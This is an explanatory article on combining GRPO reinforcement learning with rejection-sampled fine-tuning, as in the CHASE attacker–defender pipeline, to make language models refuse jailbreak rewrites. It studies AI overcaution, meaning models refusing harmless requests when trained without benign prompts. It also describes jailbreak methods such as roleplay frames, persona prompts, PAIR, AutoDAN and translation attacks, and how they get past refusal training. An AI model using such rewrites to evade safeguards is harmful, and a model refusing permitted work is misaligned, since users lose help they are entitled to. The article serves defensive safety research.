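# Combining reinforcement learning and rejection-sampled fine-tuning to make language models refuse jailbreaks

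## Jailbreak rewrites, refusal training and the two-stage recipe

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline requests for harmful help, for example with a fraud or a weapon. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and straight after pretraining it will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it further on conversations, favouring refusals of harmful requests and useful answers to harmless ones. This works fairly well on plainly worded requests, though unevenly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how models refuse, reports that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 8% of harmful requests and a reasoning version of Qwen3-32B with 38%, the lowest and highest rates among its models. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model whose weights Meta publishes, so outside researchers can retrain it.

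The refusals depend heavily on wording. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it. A jailbreak rewrite is a reworded request that the model answers even though it refuses the plain version. The rewording may set the request inside a story, give the model a character to play, present the matter as research, or add a persuasive reason for helping. Writing one takes only ordinary language and access to a chat window.

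### Why a reworded request gets an answer

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) measured how often models refuse harmful requests with and without a roleplay frame. They gave four open models 920 requests from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench, presenting each request both plainly and inside four fixed frames, such as a military briefing or a historical case study. Depending on the model, refusal rates were between 41.0% and 99.4% for the plain requests and between 0% and 10.4% for the framed ones, averaged over the frames. For three of the models, the plain requests also came with a one-line standing instruction that the framed ones lacked, which may explain part of the drop. The fourth, Gemma-2-9B, had no such instruction in either condition, and its refusals also fell sharply.

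The frame's effect depends on both the fictional scenario and the closing task instructions, and each raised harmful compliance more when the other was present. Adding the scenario to a prompt that already had the instructions raised compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the instructions to a prompt that already had the scenario raised it by 53.7 points.

Wei and colleagues' two explanations of why jailbreaks work, from 2023, are still the usual starting point. In the first, competing objectives, a prompt can set the model's training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly against its training to refuse harmful requests. In the second, mismatched generalisation, a model may be able to handle an unusual form of request without having learned to refuse harmful requests in that form, because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does.

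In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) later examined hidden states, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each token. Chat templates add a few fixed marker tokens after the user's last word. The hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the user's last word, and by whether the model went on to refuse at the last marker. Removing only the markers cut Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

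Roleplay seems to take effect between the request and the start of the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues compared harmful requests with matched harmless ones and measured how much of the internal difference between them remained under roleplay, on a scale where 1 means the same strength as in the plain version. Where roleplay had overturned a refusal, the late layers kept 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that open the answer. Where the model still refused, they kept 0.26 to 0.30 at those opening tokens. Adding the missing difference back raised refusal to 100% in the best settings, but the researchers tested this on the same requests they had used to compute the correction.

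Other rewrites don't fit this pattern. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Persona prompts suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place, rewordings of the request suppressed the harm signal, and requests disguised as code suppressed both. In the first two cases, the harm signal came back strongly once the model was writing its answer, too late to prompt a refusal. A model could therefore learn to refuse persona prompts and still gain little against rewordings that hide the harm, which is one reason to check which rewrites any refusal training used.

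### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a given answer. For example, if the request is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue, the trainer supplies a good sentence about how air scatters short wavelengths of light. The training update then changes the model's weights to make each token of that sentence more probable after that request. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of his course on training with human feedback that the loss usually counts only the tokens of the answer, not those of the request. The method is simple and reliable, but it requires an answer to train on.

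On-policy reinforcement learning trains a model on answers sampled from its current version. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scorer grades them, and the update makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. For example, if a model asked for a haiku about rain writes six poems and two have the right number of syllables, training shifts probability towards those two. Because the model learns only from its own samples, this method can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. If none of the six poems had the right number of syllables, there would be no haiku to reinforce.

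In the form common for language models, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model π has moved from a reference copy π_ref. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Without that second term a model can drift into strange text that happens to please the scorer.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a version of this method that compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

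Rejection sampling means drawing several answers to a prompt and discarding those that fail a test. Best-of-N sampling outputs the best remaining answer and leaves the model unchanged. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning trains the model on the remaining answers to many prompts. The second stage of the jailbreak defence fine-tunes the model on refusals selected this way.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed for any of this training. It freezes the model's original weights and trains a small adapter alongside them. For example, a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it has two thin matrices with 131,072 numbers in total. The model adds the product of these two matrices to the frozen matrix. Removing the adapter restores the model's original behaviour. While the adapter is on, any of the model's behaviour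 can change even though the original weights are frozen, because the model uses both to process every token.

### The CHASE pipeline

The fullest published account of the two stages together comes from the University of New South Wales, where Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, set one model to attack and another to defend. The defender is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a LoRA adapter of rank 16. Their recipe runs in this order:

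1. **Collect rewrites that the defender answers.** The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model called Hermes 4, receives harmful requests and rewords them. It learns by GRPO, without any sample jailbreaks to copy. Its reward multiplies two scores, one for getting past the defender and one for how far the answer still serves the original request, so a rewrite that succeeds by dropping the harmful part earns close to nothing. About 800 successful rewrites go into the defender's training, along with about 800 of the original requests.
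2. **Train the defender with GRPO.** It writes six answers to each prompt. An answer that complies earns 0 and a refusal earns at least 0.55, with more for a refusal that gives reasons and points to safe information. There are no harmless prompts at this stage.
3. **Sample many answers and keep the best refusal.** The trained defender answers each rewrite repeatedly at a temperature of 1.5, a setting that makes its choice of words more varied. A judge model discards every answer that is not a refusal, and the highest-rated refusal becomes the target for that rewrite.
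4. **Write synthetic refusals where none appeared.** For rewrites that the defender answered every time, a separate model supplies the refusal, at the risk of teaching the defender a voice and a reasoning that are not its own.
5. **Fine-tune on the result.** The training set has equal parts of refusals to rewrites, the defender's own refusals of the original requests, and helpful answers to harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks. The defender passes through it once.

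Reinforcement learning comes first because supervised fine-tuning needs refusals to imitate, and the starting model produces none for these rewrites, which the attacker chose because the model answers them. Reinforcement learning can produce some refusals, and it raised the defender's refusal rate on the rewrites from 0% to 48%, but its learning signal fades on prompts where all six answers earn nearly the same reward. Occasional refusals are then sampled and used as fixed targets for fine-tuning, which trains the model to refuse consistently.

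The cycle can repeat, with the attacker training against the hardened defender and producing new rewrites for another round. Markasserithodi and colleagues ran three cycles on a single graphics card. They report that one cycle lowered the average usefulness of harmful answers by 43.2% across attack methods not used in the defender's training.

Those held-out attacks come from five families:

- PAIR has a second model revise a request over several attempts, using the target's replies as feedback.
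- TAP also revises requests automatically, but searches a branching tree of alternatives and prunes the weak branches.
- AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines prompts and keeps the most successful.
- PAP rephrases a request with persuasion techniques from psychology.
- Translation attacks put the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic.

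### Measuring harmful answers and needless refusals

The most common measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that draw an answer a judge counts as harmful. This rate depends a lot on who judges and how many attempts the attack gets. Many tests count an attack on a request as successful if the judge finds any one of several answers harmful. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts give a success rate of 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, although the model is no weaker on any single attempt.

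Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured attack success rate. They ran translation attacks on three open models and scored the answers in several ways. A keyword check, which counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a rate of 96.0%, while a language model following a stricter rubric gave 2.7%. The researchers also read 50 of the final answers from one target model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

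That stricter rubric comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It has a judge model decide whether the answer is a refusal and then rate how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5. The StrongREJECT score is

(1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, c is convincingness and s is specificity. Subtracting 1 from each rating and dividing by 4 puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the formula is the average of the two. An answer that does not refuse, with c = 4 and s = 3, scores (4 + 3 − 2)/8 = 0.625. A refusal scores 0 whatever its other ratings. So does a reply that never refuses but is worthless on both counts, with c = s = 1.

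Because the score is graded, its average can fall either when a defender refuses more often or when its answers become less helpful. Suppose a defender refuses five of ten rewrites and answers the other five at 0.625 each, for an average of 0.3125. If it still answers five after training, but vaguely, with c = s = 2 and so 0.25 each, the average drops to 0.125, while an attack success rate that counts every non-refusal stays at 50%. A lower StrongREJECT score is good evidence of less harmful help, but the refusal rate is also needed to tell whether the defender refuses more often.

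Souly and colleagues tested the score against human ratings. Five raters labeled 1,361 answers, and checking for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.01 for their own rubric. They argue that part of the gap arises because prompts that get past refusal training also tend to make the model's answers worse. They tested only one judge model, GPT-4o-mini, so the result may not hold for other judges. Nguyen and colleagues, who used Qwen3-30B as the judge, acknowledge this limitation in their own figures.

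A model that refused everything would score 0 on both measures, so any evaluation of refusal training also needs to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues use the example of asking how to kill the lights in a room, which is harmless despite the word "kill". Researchers usually report the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, which depends heavily on the prompts chosen. Everyday instructions, such as those in Alpaca, seldom resemble attacks. XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary or framing, including questions about games and fictional characters.

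## Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

In the first stage, the defender trains on about 800 plain harmful requests, which it already refuses, and about 800 rewritten versions that have got past it. Markasserithodi and colleagues expected the plain requests to teach the defender to write better refusals, and the rewritten ones to teach it to refuse at all.

The researchers drew their training requests from BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts labelled for safety. Many of its unsafe entries are opinions rather than requests, so they removed these with a classifier and sampled 1,000 of the roughly 14,000 remaining prompts.

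### Scoring an answer

The defender writes its six answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.8, and a judge model scores them. The reward is

R = 0 if the answer complies

R = 0.55 + 0.45Q if the answer refuses, with Q = 0.7q + 0.3s

where q rates the refusal itself and s rates how well it redirects the user to safe information. Suppose the request is for help forging a prescription. A refusal that explains the danger and suggests how to talk to a doctor might get q = 0.9 and s = 0.8, so Q is 0.87 and the reward is 0.94. A bare "I can't help with that" might get q = 0.3 and s = 0, for a reward of 0.64. A complete set of forging instructions earns 0, and so does a vague, half-useful one.

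*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method of grading refusals by quality, used at OpenAI. The researchers broke a written policy into yes-or-no propositions about an answer, such as whether it contains an apology or judgmental language. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true, and the researchers added a weighted sum of these estimates to the ordinary reward for helpfulness. For most requests, their ideal refusal was a brief apology and a statement of inability. CHASE gives a higher reward to refusals that include reasons and advice, so a bare refusal that scores near the top under the OpenAI method could score near the bottom under CHASE.

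Both methods depend on the grader. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers by hand and found that their graders' average accuracy ranged from 43.8% for the smallest model to 93.6% for the largest. Markasserithodi and colleagues compared human ratings with the judge that scores whether an answer serves the attacker's original request, but they report no such check on the refusal quality score used to train the defender.

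### From six rewards to an update

GRPO turns the six rewards into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is the reward of answer i, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to σ so that the program never divides by zero.

If five answers comply and one refuses with a reward of 0.94, then μ is 0.157 and σ is 0.350. The refusal's advantage is +2.24 and each compliant answer's is −0.45. The advantages would be the same for the bare refusal, with its reward of 0.64, because dividing by σ cancels the size of the gap. The quality bonus therefore has no effect when a group has only one refusal, which is usually the case early in training on the rewrites, if refusals appear at all.

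The bonus starts to matter when a group contains two refusals. The floor of 0.55 keeps even a poor refusal above the group's average as long as no more than three of the six answers refuse. With four refusals, a poor one can fall below the average. For example, rewards of 0, 0, 0.55, 1, 1 and 1 average 0.59, so training makes the poorest refusal less likely, even though it was a safe answer.

The update then changes the model's weights to increase

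J = average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over the tokens of the sampled answers. All tokens in an answer have the same advantage A. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the answer.

The clip limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. Suppose the first word of a refusal had a probability of 0.10, the refusal has a positive advantage, and ε is 0.2. The objective rises until that word's probability reaches 0.12 and then stays flat, so the word no longer pushes the model to make it more likely. If the refusal had a negative advantage, the limit would be 0.08. The limits exist because the answers came from an older version of the model and become a less reliable guide as the model changes.

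The clip does nothing if the trainer makes only one update per batch, because the two versions are then identical and ρ is 1. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, trained this way and note that their logs showed no clipping for that reason. The absence of clipping in such logs doesn't mean that the model is learning.

The last term penalizes moving away from the reference model, and CHASE sets its coefficient β to 0.05. The reference is normally the model before training. That model gives harmful answers to the rewrites, so the penalty discourages each new refusal. At 0.05 the penalty is weak, but when all six rewards in a group are equal, it is the only term that still affects the update.

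Implementations also differ in how they average over tokens. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, average over the tokens of each answer first, so that every answer counts equally. Latif and colleagues average over all tokens in the batch, which gives long answers more weight. A refusal is often much shorter than a harmful answer, so when a group contains one refusal, averaging over the batch lowers the probability of the harmful answers more, and raises the probability of the refusal less, than averaging over each answer first.

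### Why there are no harmless prompts

Markasserithodi and colleagues give two reasons for leaving harmless prompts out of this stage. The starting model already answers these prompts well, with a reward of about 0.8, so the team expected them to provide almost no learning signal. They also argue that LoRA protects helpfulness because it freezes the original weights.

The second reason is weak, since the adapter can still change any behaviour. The first reason holds only while the defender keeps answering harmless prompts. If training on attacks led the defender to refuse a harmless question in two of six answers, the rewards in that group would be very unequal, and GRPO would push the defender back towards answering. Leaving out the harmless prompts removes this correction.

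Without harmless prompts in this stage, refusal is the best answer to every prompt, and a defender that refuses everything gets as much reward as one that can tell an attack from an innocent question. Only the penalty for diverging from the reference model discourages this, and the trainer computes that penalty on the harmful prompts.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) found a similar problem in agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions. When they trained agents only with penalties for bad actions, task success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing never breaks a rule. They solved this by also rewarding completed tasks. The comparison is loose, since they tested system administration and customer service rather than refusals, and CHASE rewards refusing instead of punishing compliance. But in both CHASE and penalty-only training, the reward doesn't fall when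 the model stops being useful.

CHASE adds harmless examples only in the later fine-tuning stage, while other refusal training has included measures against excessive refusal from the start. Mu and colleagues trained on about 6,700 conversations, some of which ended in requests that the model should answer, including borderline ones such as classifying a harmful text. *MAGIC* (2026), which also trains an attacker and a defender against each other, gives a fixed reward for safe answers and an equal penalty for unsafe ones, plus a separate term meant to stop the defender from refusing everything.

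### Refusals rise from 0% to 48%

After two passes through the prompts, the defender refused 48% of the rewrites, up from 0% for the starting model. These were training prompts, so the result shows that this stage changed the model's behaviour, but not that the change extends to new attacks.

Markasserithodi and colleagues say it stopped there because of what they call the variance problem. An already safety-trained model refuses the plain requests nearly every time and complies with the rewrites nearly every time. They argue that the advantages are therefore close to zero in both cases.

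Chen and colleagues worked out how often a group contains both kinds of answer. Let p be the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt is a refusal, and let G be the number of answers in the group. If the answers are independent, the chance that all of them refuse is p^G and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^G. The remaining cases are the mixed groups:

P(mixed group) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

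This is their first theorem, with refusals in place of what they call safe responses. The probability falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

| Chance of refusal per answer | 6 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

If each answer has a 1% chance of being a refusal, about 94% of groups of six contain no refusal. Every reward in such a group is 0, so every advantage is also 0. Chen and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, on harmful prompts with a safe-or-unsafe reward. About half of the groups of eight contained only unsafe answers.

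Whether more GRPO would help depends on how the 48% refusal rate is spread across the rewrites. If the trained defender refused each rewrite about half the time, the formula implies that 97% of the groups would be mixed. GRPO would still have plenty to learn from, and the obvious next step would be to train for longer, since two passes give each rewrite only 12 answers in the whole stage. If instead the defender refused 48% of the rewrites every time and answered the others every time, no group would be mixed and more GRPO would be useless.

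Markasserithodi and colleagues report only the average, so either case, or something in between, is possible. They describe the refusals as sporadic and inconsistent, which fits the first case better, but the variance problem they cite as their reason for switching to fine-tuning requires something closer to the second. The difference also matters for the sampling that follows, which will almost always produce a refusal for fine-tuning to copy if a prompt's refusal rate is 48%, but never if it is 0%.

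### Groups of refusals still train the model

The rewrites do have the variance problem, but the claim that the plain requests also give almost no signal doesn't follow from CHASE's own reward. A refusal's reward can be anywhere from 0.55 to 1, so six refusals will rarely get the same reward, and dividing by σ scales small differences up to the same size as large ones.

If six refusals receive rewards of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90, their average is 0.85 and their standard deviation is 0.034, so their advantages are about −1.46, −0.88, −0.29, +0.29, +0.88 and +1.46. In a group with three equally good refusals and three compliant answers, the advantages are only +1 and −1. The difference between a good refusal and a slightly better one can therefore affect training as much as the difference between refusing and complying.

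The signal vanishes only when scores are exactly or almost exactly tied. Ties can occur among refusals if the judge gives coarse scores, and always occur among compliant answers, which all earn 0. The signal would also be small if the trainer didn't divide by σ, since no advantage in the example would then exceed 0.05, but Markasserithodi and colleagues refer explicitly to advantages after normalisation. They also say that the plain requests teach the defender to prefer refusals with reasons, which requires a signal.

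The model learns style from these groups, because all six answers are safe and the update favours whichever ones the judge scored higher. If a gap of 0.02 between two refusals is only noise in the judge's scoring, normalisation magnifies that noise. About half of the training prompts are plain requests, so much of this stage probably just polishes refusals that were already adequate.

The same arithmetic weakens the argument about harmless prompts, because six helpful answers with rewards close to 0.8 would also have full-sized advantages unless those rewards were all equal.

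### How a rate of 0% could improve at all

If the starting model never refused a rewrite, all six rewards in every group of rewrites would have been zero, and GRPO would have had no direct training signal from them. The refusal rate still reached 48%.

The simplest explanation is that the model's true refusal rate on these rewrites was above 0%. The researchers chose the rewrites because the model had answered them. A rewrite that the model refuses three times in ten can still succeed on a given attempt and enter the collection. Its refusal rate would be 0% if measured on the answers that qualified it, but six new answers at a temperature of 0.8 would probably include a refusal.

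Even very rare refusals might be enough. Two passes through 800 rewrites give 1,600 groups. About 424 of these would be mixed if each answer had a 5% chance of being a refusal, about 94 at 1%, and about 10 at 0.1%. These numbers would grow during training, because each success makes refusals more likely. The rewrites also come from one attacker and share many fictional and roleplay framings, so learning to refuse one could make the model more likely to refuse similar ones.

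Another possibility is that training on the plain requests carries over to disguised ones. In the plain-request groups, the reward mostly favors one style of refusal over another, which doesn't obviously make refusals more common. But refusals in the preferred style name the harm and explain the objection. A model trained to do this may also become more likely to identify the harm in a disguised request.

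The paper's results don't show which of these happened. Sampling a few hundred answers per rewrite from the untrained model would show how rare refusals were at the start, and training on the rewrites alone would show how much the plain requests contributed. Markasserithodi and colleagues don't report either experiment or the share of mixed groups during training. This limits how far the result can be generalized to other models, because a defender with a true refusal rate of zero on its rewrites might not improve at all.

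### What an entropy bonus does without a safety signal

Some versions of GRPO add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many different answers. This encourages exploration, so that training doesn't settle too early on one way of responding. Chen and colleagues' second theorem describes how using the bonus to find rare refusals can go wrong.

Consider a prompt for which every answer the model is likely to write is unsafe and earns the same reward. All advantages are zero, so the training objective reduces to

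−λ_KL · D(π ‖ π_ref) + λ_H · H(π)

where H is the entropy, λ_H is the size of the bonus and λ_KL is the size of the penalty for leaving the reference model (β in the earlier formula). Neither term depends on whether an answer is safe. Maximising this sum over those answers, with their probabilities adding up to 1, gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α, with α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

When both coefficients are positive, α lies between 0 and 1, so raising the probabilities to the power α and rescaling them brings them closer together. Chen and colleagues set both coefficients to 1, which makes α 0.5, so each probability is replaced by its square root before rescaling. If the reference model gives three harmful answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the new probabilities are about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The model is just as harmful as before, but its answers are more varied.

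In their training runs, the share of unsafe answers to difficult harmful prompts also remained high, while the answers became more varied in meaning. This would make it harder to train against those answers later, since there would be more kinds to cover.

An entropy bonus can improve safety if the model already has some tendency to refuse a prompt, but otherwise it does nothing for safety. The theorem covers only the second case, because it assumes that the model cannot reach a safe answer. Suppose the list above also included a refusal with a probability of 0.01%. With α at 0.5, that probability would rise to about 0.7%, and GRPO could then sample the refusal within a few groups and start reinforcing it.

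A small entropy bonus barely changes the probabilities. With λ_KL at 1 and λ_H at 0.01, for example, α is 0.99. CHASE's training settings list no entropy bonus, so α is 1 and the best solution is the reference model. When a rewrite never draws a refusal, CHASE's first stage does nothing to encourage varied answers and only weakly pulls the model back to the original harmful ones.

### A run that learned nothing from 30 prompts

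Training can also stall when a model is so safe that all its answers in a group earn the same reward. Latif and colleagues first tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, by running GRPO on 30 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, with eight answers to each. During training, every prompt came with a system instruction to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. The model did not learn, so they enlarged the set to 800 harmful and 200 harmless prompts.

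Latif and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to groups in which every answer was already good. With the safety instruction in place, a harmful request could easily draw eight clean refusals, all with the maximum reward and therefore zero advantage. Training used each of the 30 prompts about 80 times, so once a prompt reached this point, its later uses were wasted and the few remaining prompts dominated the updates. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't record how many groups had zero advantage.

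The larger set didn't solve the problem either. Validation reward, still measured with the safety instruction, rose from 0.845 at step 50 to 0.906 at step 150, but the model didn't become measurably safer without the instruction. On 200 other harmful prompts without the instruction, the trained model gave unsafe responses 15.2% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the original. The 95% interval for the difference ran from a reduction of 1.9 percentage points to an increase of 1.6.

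Exploratory runs with other numbers of prompts ended with unsafe rates of 21.3% for 30 prompts, 23.7% for 50, 19.5% for 100, 17.4% for 500 and 16.6% for 800. Runs with more prompts generally had lower rates, but even the best only matched the untrained model. The runs may have differed in other settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of prompts.

A different method, evolution strategies, worked with the 30 prompts. It adds random noise to the model's weights to make many variants, scores each variant on a batch of prompts, and moves the weights towards the better ones. Because it compares whole models, it can still learn when all answers to one prompt earn the same reward. Latif and colleagues added a pull towards the original weights and lowered the unsafe rate to 9.9%. However, that run generated 90,000 answers compared with GRPO's 19,200, and they trained each model only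 once. The result suggests that GRPO failed to use information in the prompts, but the extra answers may account for some of the difference.

CHASE had about 1,600 prompts and used each twice, so the model was much less likely to run out of things to learn from them. The difficulty for CHASE was that the model might never have refused some of the rewrites.

### Ways to recover a signal

The most direct remedy, used by the GRPO variant DAPO, is to discard groups whose answers all earn the same reward and sample more prompts until the batch is full. This keeps those groups from diluting the update, but the model still has to generate them. With six answers per group and a 1% chance that each is a refusal, only one group in 17 is mixed, so getting one useful group takes about 100 answers. Discarding also doesn't help with the hardest rewrites, because prompts the model never refuses drop out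 and training shifts to those it already refuses now and then. The filter would keep groups of refusals with slightly different scores, unless it went by whether each answer refuses rather than by its reward.

*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents AERO, a method that draws eight answers to every prompt, then draws two more at a time for prompts with no success, until one succeeds or the sampling budget runs out. The experiments used problems with checkable answers, where a success is a correct solution. The extra sampling raised the share of prompts with at least one success by 26%, and the whole method cut training computation by almost half with no loss of accuracy. For refusals, the gain would depend on how rare they are. If each answer has a 1% chance of being a refusal, the first refusal takes 100 answers on average, and 16 answers include at least one only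 about 15% of the time.

For groups that still have no success, AERO replaces the observed success rate with (c + 1)/(n + 2) as the baseline, where c is the number of successes among n answers. With no success in eight answers, the baseline is 0.1 rather than 0, so all eight answers fall below it and training makes each of them less likely. On a jailbreak rewrite, this would push the model away from the harmful answers it had just written but not towards a refusal, so the probability could easily go to other harmful answers.

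Adding more prompts is simple and helps when the model has mastered the ones it has. It helps less when the model complies with nearly all of them. If each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of drawing a refusal, ten times as many rewrites will produce ten times as many mixed groups, but mixed groups will still make up only 0.6% of the total. A pool is more useful if its rewrites vary in difficulty, because those the model occasionally refuses can supply the first examples of refusal.

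Denser rewards distinguish between answers that CHASE treats as equal. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a judge rates each answer from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for one that directly fulfils the harmful request. The defender's reward falls in steps as the rating rises, so six harmful answers in a group can still receive different rewards.

Li and Shi give a condition for when this works. If the total reward is an outcome O plus β times some finer score Φ, then the variance within a group is

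Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

If all answers have the same outcome, the first and last terms are zero, and any signal must come from differences in Φ. A finer score that gives every harmful answer the same value therefore adds no signal when all the answers are harmful.

A finer score that varies among harmful answers can reinforce some of them. Suppose five of six answers get the worst rating of 5 and the sixth gets a 4. After normalisation, the sixth answer has an advantage of +2.24, as large as that of the single refusal in the earlier example. Training then strongly reinforces an answer that is still harmful, only slightly less so than the others. With repetition, the model may gradually learn to refuse, or it may settle on vague harmful answers, which would lower the average StrongREJECT score without changing the refusal rate. CHASE avoids this by giving all compliance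 a reward of 0, but the model then learns nothing from groups in which every answer complies.

AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), changes how several rewards are combined. It trains an attacker and a defender in conversations of one or more turns. The defender has one reward for resisting adversarial requests and another for its answers to benign ones. AdvGRPO normalises each reward separately within its group, adds them with weights, and then normalises the result across the batch. Without the separate normalisation, a reward with a wide range can outweigh one with a narrow range when a single output earns several rewards, as the attacker's prompts do.

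It doesn't help the defender learn from groups in which every answer gets the same reward. All the answers in a group respond to a single request, which is either adversarial or benign, so only one of the two rewards applies. The advantages within the group are therefore the same as in ordinary GRPO, and six equal rewards still give six advantages of zero. The final step across the batch doesn't change this, because the advantages in every group already add up to zero. However, AdvGRPO's attack score measures how far an answer satisfies the harmful request, so it can separate some harmful answers from others, with the same risk as any graded reward. AdvGRPO also improves on CHASE's first stage by including benign requests from the beginning.

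Chen and colleagues tested three of the general remedies on Qwen3-8B. Their measure of safety error averages the rates of harmful answers on three test sets with the rate of needless refusals on XSTest. Ordinary GRPO scored 15.5%. GDPO, the separate normalisation that AdvGRPO uses, scored 16.1%, and two methods designed for groups with equal rewards, NGRPO and MDP-GRPO, scored 16.1% and 16.5%. None of the three remedies had a lower error than ordinary GRPO, but the differences are small and come from one model, so they are weak evidence that the remedies make safety worse.

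These methods rearrange or reweight answers the model has already written. If none of them is a refusal, the update has no refusal to strengthen, and someone has to supply one from outside. Chen and colleagues' method, Beacon, does this within reinforcement learning by adding a safe reference answer to the training objective for each harmful prompt. CHASE keeps reinforcement learning and fine-tuning separate, and first searches the defender's own answers for refusals worth copying.

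## Selecting the model's best refusals

With the first stage finished, Markasserithodi and colleagues select refusals for fine-tuning. The procedure for each of the roughly 800 rewrites is:

1. Sample N answers from the defender at a temperature of 1.5.
2. Keep the answers that the StrongREJECT judge marks as refusals (r = 1).
3. Among these, choose the one with the highest quality score Q, the same score that the first stage rewarded.
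4. If there is no refusal to choose from, have another model write one.

If two of four answers are harmful, one is a bare refusal, and one is a refusal with reasons and advice, the last would normally become the fine-tuning target.

For the plain requests, the researchers skip this procedure and use the defender's greedy answer, generated by always choosing the most probable next token.

CHASE picks the top answer to each prompt. Lambert describes an alternative that pools the answers to all prompts and takes the highest-scoring ones overall. In his example of five prompts with four answers each, the top five include two answers to one prompt and none to another. For refusals, pooling would favour the rewrites that the defender already handles well and leave out the ones it most needs to learn to handle.

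The trainer also chooses other settings. Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a textbook chapter, notes that the method has no standard implementation, although many well-known training pipelines use it. Lambert suggests sampling 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. Markasserithodi and colleagues do not report how many answers they sampled per prompt.

### How many rewrites yield a refusal

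If p is again the chance that one sampled answer is a refusal, and the samples are independent, the chance that N of them include at least one refusal is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance of refusal per answer | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 23% |

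Sampling finds refusals without making them more likely, so it helps to run reinforcement learning first, which raises p. If reinforcement learning raises p from 0.1% to 5% on some rewrite, then by this formula the chance of finding at least one refusal among 16 answers goes from 1.6% to 56%.

When p is small, coverage depends almost entirely on the product Np, so making refusals five times as likely raises coverage about as much as sampling five times as many answers. Covering 95% of rewrites takes 59 answers per rewrite if p is 5%, 299 if it is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%, so sampling alone soon becomes impractical for the hardest rewrites.

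Markasserithodi and colleagues don't report coverage either. Their average refusal rate of 48% only limits it to a range, because coverage also depends on how the refusals are spread across the rewrites. If the defender refused each rewrite 48% of the time, 16 samples would cover practically all of them. If it always refused some rewrites and never refused the others, coverage would be 48% for any N. Coverage can't be lower than that if the defender refused as often during selection as it did when the researchers measured the 48%, because a rewrite's coverage is never below its p. The other model may therefore have written anything from almost none of the 800 targets to about 416 of them.

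A mixture seems more likely than either extreme. For example, the defender might refuse 40% of the rewrites 95% of the time, another 40% of them 25% of the time, and the remaining 20% never. The average would again be 48%, and drawing 16 samples per rewrite would produce at least one refusal for about 80% of the rewrites.

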